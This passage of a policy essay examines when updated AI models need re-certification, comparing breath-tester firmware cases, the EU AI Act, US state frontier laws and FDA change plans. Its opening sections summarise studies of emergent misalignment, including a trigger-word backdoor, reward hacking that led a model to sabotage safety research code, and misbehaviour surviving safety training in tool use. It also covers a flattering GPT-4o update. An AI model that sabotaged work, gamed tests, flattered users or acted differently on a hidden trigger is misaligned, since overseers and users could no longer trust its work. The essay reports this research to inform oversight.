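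If that result holds for larger models, repair is easy and developers have little excuse for not doing it. But they have to know about the damage first. The researchers knew what to look for, whereas a company that has fine-tuned a model to write database queries may never test how it responds to questions about poisons.

### Narrow training and broad misbehaviour

Refusal rates do not measure another kind of change. Betley and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks whose answers contained undisclosed security flaws, then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions chosen to bring out the effect, about 20 percent of its answers were classed as misaligned, such as saying that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers. The rate was about 6 percent on 48 questions fixed in advance, which is a better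 guide to how common the behaviour was. In the version that *Nature* published in January 2026, the rate was as high as half for some models.

A standard test of refusals would have missed most of this. On one such test, the model complied with only about 4 percent of harmful requests, while a model the team had trained to drop its refusals complied with about 65 percent. A certifier who tested only refusals would have judged the first model much safer, even though it was the one volunteering malicious advice.

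Two further experiments also raise problems for a certifier. In one, the team trained a model on similar flawed code but rewrote the requests so that the user asked for flawed code to teach a security class. That model did not misbehave elsewhere. The difference seems to come from what the training implied about the assistant's intentions, which an automatic scan of the code would not detect. In the other, the training answers contained flaws only when the request included a particular word. The resulting model gave misaligned answers about half the time when the word was present and almost never otherwise. A fixed set of test prompts would detect this only if it included the word.

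Other teams have reproduced the effect with different data and much smaller models. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports, and saw misaligned answers as much as 40 percent of the time. Some effect appeared even in a model with half a billion weights, which is tiny by current standards. *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (Soligo, Turner and colleagues, 2025) examined why the models did not learn only to give bad medical advice. A model could learn this, but only if the training also penalised changes in its other answers. Without that penalty, general misbehaviour was easier to learn. If so, a developer can't assume that training on a narrow subject has narrow effects.

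Anthropic researchers found a similar effect in conditions closer to ordinary development than training on sabotaged code. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025) used programming exercises from the company's real training, in which a model earns a reward when its code passes automatic tests. Some exercises had loopholes that let a model pass without solving the problem. The researchers gave a model documents describing such tricks and then trained it on the exercises. Once it had learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in other ways. When asked to work on a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the code about 12 percent of the time.

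The team then applied ordinary safety training, using prompts that resembled conversations. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved when it worked on longer tasks with tools. A certificate based on conversational tests would have covered only the behaviour that the training had repaired. Telling the model during training that exploiting the loopholes was acceptable in this setting reduced the wider misbehaviour by 75 to 90 percent, although the model went on cheating. This fits Betley's result with the security class, where the same kind of code did no wider harm if the user had asked for it.

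In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found that a pattern of internal activity they associated with a toxic character strengthened in models with this problem. Training on a few hundred harmless examples restored normal behaviour. A developer could check for the pattern after each update as an early warning, but outside assessors usually cannot, since they see only the model's answers.

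### The flattering update to GPT-4o

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o is a well-documented case of the same problem in a product used by hundreds of millions of people. The company released the update on 24 and 25 April. It had made five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness since launching it in May 2024, all under the same name. OpenAI expected the April update to be subtle and did not announce it.

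Users soon found the new version sycophantic, in that it flattered them and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on What We Missed with Sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also endorsed users' doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. On the night of 27 April the company changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On 28 April it began returning everyone to the previous version, which took about a day.

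OpenAI traced the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Together, the changes weakened an existing reward that had limited flattery. Testing each change separately would probably not have revealed this combined effect, so an approval process that reviews changes one at a time could also miss it.

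OpenAI's usual tests before release gave good results, and people in a trial with a small share of users seemed to like the new version. Some of its expert testers said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test that measured sycophancy, and it released the update because the results were positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

The user trial was a poor check for this fault. People tend to enjoy agreement, so a flattering model will get better ratings in training and do better in a trial that measures whether users like it. New Jersey had a similar problem. The state wanted fewer third breaths and got them, so version 3.11 was a success if judged only by their number.

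OpenAI could undo its update within days because it had kept the previous version and ran every copy of the model itself. New Jersey's instruments were in police stations across seventeen counties. When the court ruled in March 2008, more than three years after Middlesex County began using version 3.11, the state still had to have the replacement written.

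## When a change is large enough to need a new approval

A certification scheme needs a rule for deciding which changes require a new approval. New Jersey changed the rule for accepting a breath test and relied on the old approval until defendants challenged this. OpenAI repeatedly changed GPT-4o's manner while keeping the same name. An assessor who required a new approval after every edit would never finish, but without any such requirement the original approval would cover whatever the manufacturer released next. Courts and legislatures have used four criteria. A system may need a new approval when it no longer fits its approved description, when the change affects the property the assessor certified, when the change exceeds a set quantity such as an amount of training, or when the intended use changes.

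### Four thresholds

The English courts relied on the description in the approval order, so under *Breckon* a modified breath tester stayed approved as long as it still fitted that description. Anyone with the order and the device can apply this rule without running a test, and for an AI model a hash of the weights would make the description exact. But a loose description, such as a trade name, allows changes that should need a new approval. A certificate tied to a hash would lapse after any further training, even on the single example that restored a damaged model's refusals in the *Safety at One Shot* experiments, so a developer who found a fault in an approved model would have a reason not to fix it.

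Douglas Hurd judged changes by the certified property in 1987, when he called changes to the Intoximeter minor because they did not affect its analytical functions. In principle this is the right test, because the certificate exists to vouch for that property, and a tiny change can damage it while a large one leaves it intact. In practice, somebody has to test the updated system to find out whether the property has changed, which is much of the work the threshold was supposed to save. The rule also protects only what the assessor thought to certify. For example, a certificate covering only refusals would probably have stayed valid for the GPT-4o model that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code.

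A numerical threshold needs no such judgement. Developers know before they start whether a planned change will exceed it, and an outsider could in principle check their answer against records of chips and electricity. For AI the usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training. But 20 cents' worth of training removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusals, and any threshold low enough to cover that change would cover practically every customer who fine-tunes a model for any purpose.

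A change of use can be the most dangerous change, and it may not alter the system at all. An insurer that has tested a chatbot for drafting letters has little evidence about how well it would decide claims. The insurer also knows when it has made the switch, so a rule requiring new approval for each new use is easy to follow. But that rule would not have covered version 3.11 of the Alcotest, which did the same job for the same police as version 3.8 but accepted tests that the older version would have rejected. The rule is also difficult to apply to general models. If a developer says that its model is for answering questions on any subject, it is hard to see what would count as a new use.

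### High-risk systems in the European Union

Under the EU's AI Act, a change to a system's properties or its use can require a new approval, unless the provider planned the change in advance. The provider is the company that develops a system and puts it on the market under its own name. SpringLex's *Article 25 Responsibilities along the AI value chain*, an annotated copy of the law, defines a "substantial modification" as a change made after the system is on the market or in use that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment. The change must also either alter the purpose for which the provider assessed the system or affect its compliance with the Act's requirements for high-risk systems, which include risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

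Under Article 43, in the text published by SpringLex (2024), a substantially modified system needs a new conformity assessment even if it stays with the organisation already using it. For most high-risk uses, including recruitment and public benefits, the provider carries out this assessment itself. By contrast, a British manufacturer that revised an approved breath tester had to satisfy an outside laboratory.

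Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants and retrains the model on recent applications. If the original assessment covered the retraining, it is not a substantial modification. Otherwise the company has to test whether the system still meets the requirements, including the accuracy it declared.

The Act is less clear about an update that nobody has tested. Under the definition, a change counts if compliance "is affected". The introductory text, which the European Commission's *Recital 128* reproduces, calls for a new assessment whenever a change "may affect" compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not override its articles, so the narrower wording probably prevails. The choice of wording determines who has to resolve the uncertainty, much as the presumption about firmware did in the English cases. If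 a possible effect is enough, the provider has to investigate before relying on the old assessment, but if only an actual effect counts, a regulator would have to demonstrate one in a system that the provider controls.

According to the European Commission's *Article 25*, which reflects amendments up to 27 July 2026, a distributor, user or other third party becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. An employer that sets a general chatbot to rank job applicants would meet the last condition even if it left the model's weights unchanged. The original provider is then no longer the provider of that system, but it generally has to cooperate with the new provider unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses beforehand.

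None of this applies yet. The July 2026 amendment, known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as toys and lifts. An early draft from the Council of the European Union (2026) pointed to delays in preparing the technical standards that providers need to comply. For most systems already on the market when the duties begin, the rules will apply only if the design later changes significantly, so their providers will have a reason to describe changes as small.

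### General-purpose models and the one-third rule

Since August 2025, the AI Act has applied separate rules to general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. A model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to carry "systemic risk", and its provider must evaluate it, report serious incidents and protect it from theft. The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes its provider, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) address that question.

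The Commission treats everything the original developer does after starting the large pretraining run, the first and main stage of training, as part of one model's life, whether before or after release, so the developer's changes never produce a new model. On this view, OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o were all part of a single model's life. This prevents a developer from escaping its duties by renaming a product or calling an update minor, and the developer has to assess systemic risks continuously. But no particular update requires anyone outside the company to review the model again.

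Changes by another company fall under a numerical rule. The Commission regards the modifier as the provider if the change significantly alters the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its "indicative criterion" for this is that the modification used more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Modifiers often don't know the original figure, because developers tend to keep it private, so the guidelines supply substitutes:

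| What the modifier knows | Line for the modification |
|---|---|
| The original model's training compute, or enough to estimate it | One third of that figure |
| Only that the original model carries systemic risk | One third of 10²⁵, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations |
| Neither, for any other general-purpose model | One third of 10²³, or about 3.3 × 10²² operations |

The substitutes can be stricter than the main rule. If a developer used 6 × 10²⁵ operations, a modifier who knows this may use up to 2 × 10²⁵, while one who does not must stop at about 3.3 × 10²⁴, a sixth as much. A developer's secrecy therefore tightens the rule for its customers, but few will notice, because a single Nvidia H100 chip, doing perhaps 3.5 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, would need about 300 years to reach even the lower limit.

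The Commission chose a fraction so that the rule would treat large and small models alike. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of weights multiplied by the number of tokens the model trains on. Running the same data through a model with ten times as many weights takes about ten times the compute, so a fixed line would penalise people who modify large models. In a fraction, the number of weights cancels out:

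modification compute / original compute ≈ (weights × new tokens) / (weights × original tokens) = new tokens / original tokens

The rule therefore depends mostly on the amount of training text. A modifier crosses the threshold by training on more than a third as many tokens as the original developer did, counting repeats.

A modifier that crosses the threshold takes on fairly modest duties if the original model was an ordinary one. It has to document its changes, follow a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of that data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified version does too, and the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the heavier duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would affect the risk.

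It can also be unclear who made the modification. A customer who fine-tunes a model through the developer's paid service never holds the weights, and the Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified a model. The guidelines do not bind companies, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines.

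### Modified models under three American state laws

Laws in California, New York and Illinois regulate the developers of the most powerful AI models and concern catastrophic risks such as help with biological weapons or large cyberattacks. A developer that substantially changes a covered model has to publish a new report, but the states do not approve models.

California's *SB 53*, which has applied since January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material modification by the developer, so successive updates add up. A model that starts at 9 × 10²⁵ operations becomes a frontier model once further training adds more than 10²⁵.

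A developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. The report must cover matters such as intended uses and restrictions. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part.

Illinois's SB 315 uses nearly the same words. The bill's text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires a large developer to publish a safety framework that describes how it decides when a model has changed enough to require a new report. The law firm Crowell & Moring notes in *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* that the law doesn't define "substantial". The company therefore sets its own threshold, but it must publish that threshold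 and keep to it, and from 2028 an independent auditor will check whether it has. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but according to McDermott's analysis of the bill, *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, the transparency reports are also not required until 2028.

New York's amended RAISE Act also takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three states as using the same core template, with closely matching definitions and thresholds, so New York presumably requires a new report for a substantially modified model too.

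Letting the company define "substantial" has some merit. Anthropic or OpenAI knows far better than a legislator which kinds of update tend to alter dangerous capabilities, and a published criterion gives critics something specific to challenge. But a company can choose a criterion that its own updates rarely meet. The laws concern catastrophic risk, so a criterion that ignored flattery would also be reasonable under them. An update like GPT-4o's might then need no new report.

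The state laws cover less of what happens when somebody else changes a model. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* quotes the statutory definition of a frontier developer, under which the person must have used, or intend to use, enough compute to meet the 10²⁶ threshold. A small firm that downloads a frontier model and removes its safeguards has used almost no compute, so it appears to have no reporting duty for the result. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered more of these changes. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, it set a separate compute threshold for fine-tuned models. It also defined a "post-training modification" to include giving a model tools or data, removing its safeguards and combining it with other software, which is much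 closer to how AI systems change after release.

### How well compute tracks what matters

The one-third rule misses small fine-tuning runs by a wide margin. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on about two trillion tokens, so a modifier would have to train on some 670 billion to reach the threshold. The 100 harmless-looking examples in He, Xia and Henderson's experiment come to 500,000 tokens, even at a generous 1,000 tokens each and five passes through the data. That is less than a millionth of the threshold. The run would still fall far short if the fraction were lowered from a third to a hundredth, or even a thousandth.

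Under the guidelines, one third is only an indicator of a "significant change", so the European Commission could in theory treat someone who makes a tiny modification with drastic effects as a provider. Its other statements give little sign that it intends to. The Commission's *General FAQ* describes modifiers as becoming providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically above one third. The Commission also acknowledges in the guidelines that few modifications may currently meet the criterion, which it calls primarily forward-looking.

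The 10²⁶ threshold has a different problem: it may no longer identify the most capable models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Jared Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote on 4 December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 used fewer than 10²⁶ operations, including some that advanced the state of the art. He attributes this to better algorithms. A LessWrong post, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), reports a clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning, so counting later training does not solve the problem.

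Under the statutory wording, most of the year's Claude models are probably not frontier models in California, and would not be in New York or Illinois, whatever their capabilities. A commenter on the LessWrong post noted that the statement covers only "most" models, so the largest, Mythos and Fable, may have used more compute than the threshold. If they did, Anthropic would still be a frontier developer and would have to publish a framework and write reports for those models. The other models would still fall outside the definition, and this gap would matter more for a company that reached the same capabilities without ever training a model above the threshold. The EU's systemic-risk threshold is ten times lower and would cover any Claude model between the two, though Kaplan did not publish the compute of each model.

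He also said that public estimates of Claude's training compute had typically been too high, which suggests that outsiders would have trouble checking whether a model has crossed a compute threshold. If their estimates can be off by a factor of several, they can't tell which side of the threshold a model is on.

Kaplan's post supplies some evidence that later training can change a model a great deal. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text before its later training. Their scores on Anthropic's index of capabilities were 130, 133 and 140. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had better pretraining results than OpenAI's reasoning model o3 but scored lower on the index, 137 to 149. The index results came from differing test set-ups, and the two companies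 measured loss on different data, so small gaps mean little. The figures also don't show how much computing the later training took. But they make it risky to assume that pretraining settled a model's capabilities. If the three Sonnets shared a pretraining run, which would fit their similar losses, the Commission would treat them as one model throughout.

### Why regulators keep a bright line

In its guidelines, the Commission acknowledges that compute is "an imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and justifies using it mainly on administrative grounds. The Commission considers it infeasible to list every capability that would make a model general-purpose. Compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in one number, which companies can estimate fairly easily, even before training begins. A spokesperson quoted in The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a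 general purpose AI model or not* added that many European businesses adapt existing models, and that small modifications should not burden them unduly.

California's legislature wrote similar preferences into law. The Department of Technology has to review the definition of a frontier model every year. Under Public.law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14*, it must weigh whether a definition is simple to apply, lets a developer determine early whether the law covers it, and can be verified by people other than the developer. Compute does well on the first two criteria. Given Kaplan's remark about public estimates, it looks harder to verify, at least without access to a company's records.

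Moving the line in either direction has drawbacks. A lower one would bring more of the capable models back under the law, but David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected in November 2026 that a proposed line of 10²⁵ FLOPs would burden smaller developers and favour richer laboratories. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports that he compared this with leading models, which he put at about 10²⁷. His concern about small firms is reasonable, but the comparison doesn't fit well with Kaplan's account of frontier models that used less than a tenth of that. California and Illinois partly address the concern by reserving the heavier duties for companies with large revenues, which a compute line alone can't do.

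The administrative case is strong for deciding which companies need a safety process, because that decision comes early, covers many firms, and does little harm if it is only roughly right. The case is much weaker for deciding whether a particular modified model should keep its certificate. Someone who spends 20 cents modifying a model may change the certified property more than someone who spends millions, and is also the person least likely to have checked the effect.

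A certifier can decide separately whether a system has changed and how much testing the change needs, instead of setting one threshold for both. The statutes tend to merge these decisions. Under Britain's 2013 guide to type approval, every firmware revision, however small, changed the device's description and so needed a new order, but the Home Office could waive some of the testing depending on the revision's likely effect on the instrument.

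For an AI model, a new hash could trigger a short set of tests on the certified properties, and only a model that failed them, or one put to a new use, would need the full assessment. The refusal test worked out earlier is small enough to run after every update. The flattering version of GPT-4o would have passed it, as it passed OpenAI's own tests, so the certifier would have to add a test whenever a new kind of fault was found.

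## Approving changes in advance

A certifier can approve a range of future changes together with the original system, instead of reviewing every new version or leaving updates to the developer. The developer submits a predetermined change plan, which lists the changes it expects to make and the tests each must pass. Once the certifier has accepted the plan, the developer can make those changes without applying again, but anything outside the list needs new approval.

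How much control the certifier keeps depends on the wording of the plan. Allowing "improvements to accuracy" would amount to trusting the developer, while allowing only a change of screen colour would in effect approve only the current version.

### New Jersey's conditions for future firmware

In *Chun*, the New Jersey Supreme Court ordered specific corrections to Draeger's firmware and set three conditions for revisions that Draeger had not yet written.

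The first was a lock on the firmware that allowed only the manufacturer, Draeger, to alter it. The special master had proposed giving the State Police coordinators that ability too, and the state and the defendants agreed, but the State Bar Association objected. The court sided with the association because it wanted every instrument to run the same firmware and because the defendants had criticised Draeger's programming. Coordinators could still install the versions that Draeger supplied.

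The second condition was that every printed result show the firmware version, since the justices expected courts to see results from several versions at once. The third was that the state give public notice of the specific changes. The special master had recommended that the state publish its revisions, but the court thought this might not be enough. It said a generic announcement that the firmware had been revised "will not suffice".

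These conditions make a change visible but do not require anyone to test it. The lock prevents local tampering, but it would not have stopped version 3.11, which Draeger itself wrote at the state's request. The notice helps only if a lawyer reads it, understands the change and has a client for whom a challenge is worth the cost. By then the police would probably be using the new version.

The court's list of corrections was closer to a change plan. It gave the exact arithmetic for the tolerance, so anyone could check a printed result against it. But the court did not require the corrected firmware to pass a set of tests before police used it.

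### Software updates in measurement law

Officials who regulate petrol pumps, electricity meters and taximeters have long dealt with software that changes after approval. OIML's document D 31 sets out general requirements for software in measuring instruments, which the organisation uses when it writes rules for particular types of instrument. WELMEC, an association of European measurement authorities, publishes a more detailed guide, 7.2, for instruments under the EU's Measuring Instruments Directive. The directive does not cover breath testers, but the same methods would work for them.

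Both documents let a manufacturer separate the legally relevant software, the part that affects the measurement or protects its result, from the rest. In a petrol pump, this includes the code that calculates litres and price from the fuel flow, but not the code that shows advertisements. If the advertising code can reach the measuring code only through a fixed set of harmless commands, the manufacturer can change the advertising code without a new approval. If the two are mixed together, the whole program counts as legally relevant.

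The instrument must also be able to identify its legally relevant software, often with a checksum, which is a number calculated from the code. An inspector compares the checksum with the one on the certificate. A simple checksum exposes accidental changes, but someone who alters the code on purpose may be able to produce a matching one. Instruments at higher risk of fraud therefore need a stronger method, such as a digital signature.

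D 31 describes two ways to install a new version of the legally relevant part:

| | Verified update | Traced update |
|---|---|---|
| Installation | A technician loads the new version, usually after breaking a seal | The instrument receives and installs the new version automatically |
| Check before use | An inspector or other authorised person verifies the instrument and renews the seal | A fixed part of the software, which no update can replace, checks that the new version is genuine and complete |
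| If the check fails | The instrument stays out of legal use | The instrument keeps the old version or stops working |
| Record | The inspector's report and the new seal | A log of every attempt, with the time, the old and new versions and who sent the update |

Each country's law determines whether traced updates are allowed. An inspector does not have to visit for a traced update, but the authority must still have approved the new version. The checks on the instrument show only that it is running the approved version.

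Most AI providers run their models on their own servers, so the traced update is the closer parallel, and its log would provide the version record needed to review past decisions. Separation is harder to apply to AI models. A provider can isolate its billing system or web page from the model, but it can't divide the weights into relevant and irrelevant parts, so all of them have to count as relevant.

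Britain's 2013 guide to type approval was stricter than the traced update procedure. The Home Office suggested that manufacturers keep the analytical software separate from the user interface, but any revision to either still needed a new approval order. It also preferred that manufacturers change firmware by replacing the memory modules that held it.

### Change plans for medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the most developed system of advance approval, which it uses for medical devices that contain AI. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the agency's rules require it to evaluate a device at one point in time, on the assumption that the device will stay largely the same. A significant change normally requires another submission. The FDA proposed an alternative in 2019, and Congress gave it a legal basis in December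 2022 with section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. If the FDA has authorised a manufacturer's plan for changes, the manufacturer can make changes consistent with that plan without the new submission they would otherwise require.

The agency's advice to manufacturers is in the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). The current edition, the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), dates from August 2025 and keeps the same three parts. The guidance does not bind manufacturers, but the statute does. The 2024 edition describes the parts in detail:

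| Part of the plan | What the manufacturer describes |
|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change and its expected effect on performance, how often it will happen, whether software or a person will make it, and whether it will be the same in every hospital |
| Modification protocol | The data, the retraining method, the tests with pass marks fixed in advance, and the steps for releasing the update and telling users |
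| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of the changes, and how the tests control those risks |

The FDA recommends that a plan include a limited number of specific changes that the manufacturer can test, such as retraining on more data of the same kind or accepting images from another make of scanner. The device must keep its intended use, and changing the plan generally requires a new submission. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device may be treated as adulterated and misbranded, and the FDA can then seek to seize it or obtain a court injunction.

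To guard against gradual decline, the manufacturer compares each modified version with the original as well as with the previous one. If each update could score 2 points lower than the previous version, with no comparison to the original, five updates could lose 10 points. Under the 510(k) route, a company can get a rival device cleared by showing that it is equivalent to one already on the market. If the older device has a change plan, the statute requires the company to compare its device with the version the FDA originally reviewed, not one changed under the plan.

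If an update fails its test and the manufacturer cannot resolve the failure, the manufacturer must record it and not release the update. It may test again if it finds that the cause was unrelated to the plan. That exception is reasonable, since a corrupted file or a broken server can spoil a test, but it resembles what the Massachusetts breath-testing office did when it set failed instruments aside and tried them again later. Unlike that office, the manufacturer has to find a cause and keep the record. But the manufacturer itself judges whether the cause justifies a retest, and the record stays in its own files unless the FDA asks for it.

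### How many devices have a plan

Few manufacturers have used the system so far. In *Use and Public Reporting of Predetermined Change Control Plans*, Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026) studied AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Of 794 devices, 43 (5.4 percent) had a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), as Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*. The researchers considered this a missed opportunity and could not identify why so few manufacturers had used the plans.

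The public can see only part of what the FDA approved. For 72 percent of the 43 devices, the published information covered the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how users would be told. The preprint *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* examined the public summaries of 34 radiology devices with plans, 22 of them cleared in 2025. None of the summaries mentioned continuous monitoring or a level of drift that would trigger retraining. The FDA gives such triggers as an example of what to put in the protocol. The full plans may include them, but a hospital that relies on the summary cannot tell. For 9 of the 34 devices, the FDA's database and the device's summary did not match, so any count of these plans is approximate.

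### Fibresolve's second version

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company IMVARIA, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, together with a change plan. The second version adds a model that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If the lung capacity measurement is missing, the software uses the first version.

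Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026) describe the test in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. Both versions were run on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The plan required the new version to be no more than 10 percentage points worse than the old one on sensitivity (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) and on specificity (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly clears).

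| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference in points (95% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 (−0.5 to +3.7) |

The update passed because the lower end of each range was well above −10. The improvement was small, with three more patients correctly identified and three fewer false alarms, and could be due to chance.

The margin was generous enough that the update would still have passed if the second version had found three fewer patients than the first, instead of three more. The range for the change in sensitivity would then have been about −9.1 to +1.2. The stronger safeguard was a separate requirement, also applied to the original device, that sensitivity be reliably above 30 percent and specificity above 80 percent. With three fewer patients found, the new version would probably have failed the sensitivity requirement.

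Most of the researchers work for IMVARIA, so the company was testing its own update, as the plan allows. Testing both versions on the same patients makes them easier to compare, just as a fixed reference does in a control test. But each time a company reuses a test set, it learns more about which changes score well on those patients. After several updates, a good score could partly reflect that knowledge, so a plan should also say when the manufacturer must collect new test data.

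### The proposal to exempt experienced developers

Some manufacturers wanted more freedom than a plan gives them. In October 2025 Harrison.ai, a developer of radiology software, asked the FDA to exempt several kinds of radiology AI from 510(k) review. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) objected that the petition would let a company with one cleared product release others of the same class without review, including ones with entirely new designs.

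The FDA denied the petition to exempt radiology AI devices on 1 April 2026. It cited variable performance, the risk of false results and the limits of monitoring after sale (Becker's Hospital Review, *FDA denies exemption request for radiology AI devices*). It also reasoned that a company holding a clearance might have no experience with the processes used to develop the cleared device, and suggested that change plans could achieve some of the petition's aims (Carey, *FDA strikes down radiology AI 510(k) exemption arguments*).

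A good record provides some evidence about a developer but much less about a particular update, as Draeger's version 3.11 showed in New Jersey.

### Planned changes under the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has a shorter version of the same idea, an exception for changes that the provider planned at the first conformity assessment. Article 43 expressly applies the exception to high-risk systems that keep learning after release, if the technical documentation describes the planned changes to the system and its performance.

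The Act does not specify how detailed the description must be, as *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out, so it matters who reads it. Many AI medical devices need review by an outside assessor, who can reject a vague plan. A provider of recruitment software assesses its own compliance, so it could write "periodic retraining on recent applications" into its documents and rely on that phrase for years. The software would still have to meet the Act's accuracy requirements, and a regulator could later ask for the documents, but nobody outside the company would have agreed to the plan before the first update.

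### Version 3.11 under each scheme

Suppose each of these schemes had been in force when New Jersey doubled the Alcotest's tolerance.

| Scheme | Who would have reviewed version 3.11 before use | Would the review have caught the change? |
|---|---|---|
| New Jersey's 2008 conditions | Nobody, but the public would have had notice | Yes, if the notice gave both tolerances and a lawyer objected |
| D 31 and WELMEC 7.2 | The approving authority | Only if it examined the rule for accepting a test as well as the measurements |
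| Britain's 2013 guide | The Home Office's laboratory | Probably, unless the tolerance was on the list of adjustable settings |
| FDA change plan | The FDA, if the plan did not list the change | Probably. If the plan did list it, only if the protocol tested which breaths the instrument accepts |
| EU planned changes | The provider | Probably not, because measured accuracy was the same |

The British scheme does best because its guide includes a test of the acceptance rule on people. The laboratory supervises six volunteers who have drunk alcohol and then rinse their mouths with more. The instrument must reject their breaths until the extra alcohol has gone, and the two breaths it then accepts must agree within limits set in the guide. An instrument with a doubled tolerance could accept pairs that broke those limits. The scheme's weak point is its list of data parameters that a manufacturer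 may change without a new approval. If the Home Office had agreed to put the tolerance on that list, nobody would have had to repeat the test after changing it.

The measurement-law scheme would have treated the tolerance as legally relevant, because it determines whether a result counts. A traced update would have recorded when each instrument received version 3.11. But the state wanted the change and would have approved it if it had also been the approving authority. The notice in New Jersey's conditions is useful here because it goes to people with a reason to object.

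An FDA-style plan that required only the accuracy tests firmware 3.11 passed would have let it through. The plan would have stopped 3.11 if the plan had also required running the new firmware on the readings stored from Pennsauken and limited how many previously rejected tests the firmware could accept.

### Models that change in ways no plan can list

The main objection to using such plans for general-purpose AI is that nobody can list what an update will change. The FDA wants specific changes whose effects a manufacturer can test, but further training can alter a model's answers on any subject. No plan written beforehand would have mentioned the malicious advice that GPT-4o gave after Betley and colleagues trained it on insecure code. The RSNA makes a related point about medical imaging, where foundation models (large models trained for general use) can do many tasks with little training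 for each.

Regulators have not settled how to assess devices built on generative AI. In August 2026, the FDA (2026) asked in a discussion paper how it should assess them before and after release. In October, US and British officials were still discussing frameworks better suited to these products, according to RAPS's *FDA, MHRA officials eye streamlined frameworks for regulating genAI*. An authorised change plan does not permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. A newly trained successor would therefore probably fall outside the plan.

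The best reply is that a plan has to list the kinds of change and the tests, but not the consequences of each change. The FDA already expects manufacturers to test specifications that a change could affect by accident. For an AI model, that would mean running every test after every change, whatever its purpose. A developer that trained its model to write better code would also have to test how it answers ordinary questions.

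Fibresolve's margin test is a good model for the pass marks. The refusal test described earlier raises an alarm only if it finds strong evidence of a fall, so a developer who runs too few prompts will usually pass. A margin test reverses this, because the developer must show that any fall is smaller than the margin. Suppose the margin is 2 points and both versions refuse 98 of 100 dangerous prompts:

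standard error = √(2 × 0.98 × 0.02 / 100) ≈ 0.020

At the usual 5 percent level, the developer has to allow for a fall of 1.645 standard errors, or 3.3 points, so the update fails even though the two scores are identical. With about 600 prompts per version, an update that changed nothing would pass about 80 percent of the time.

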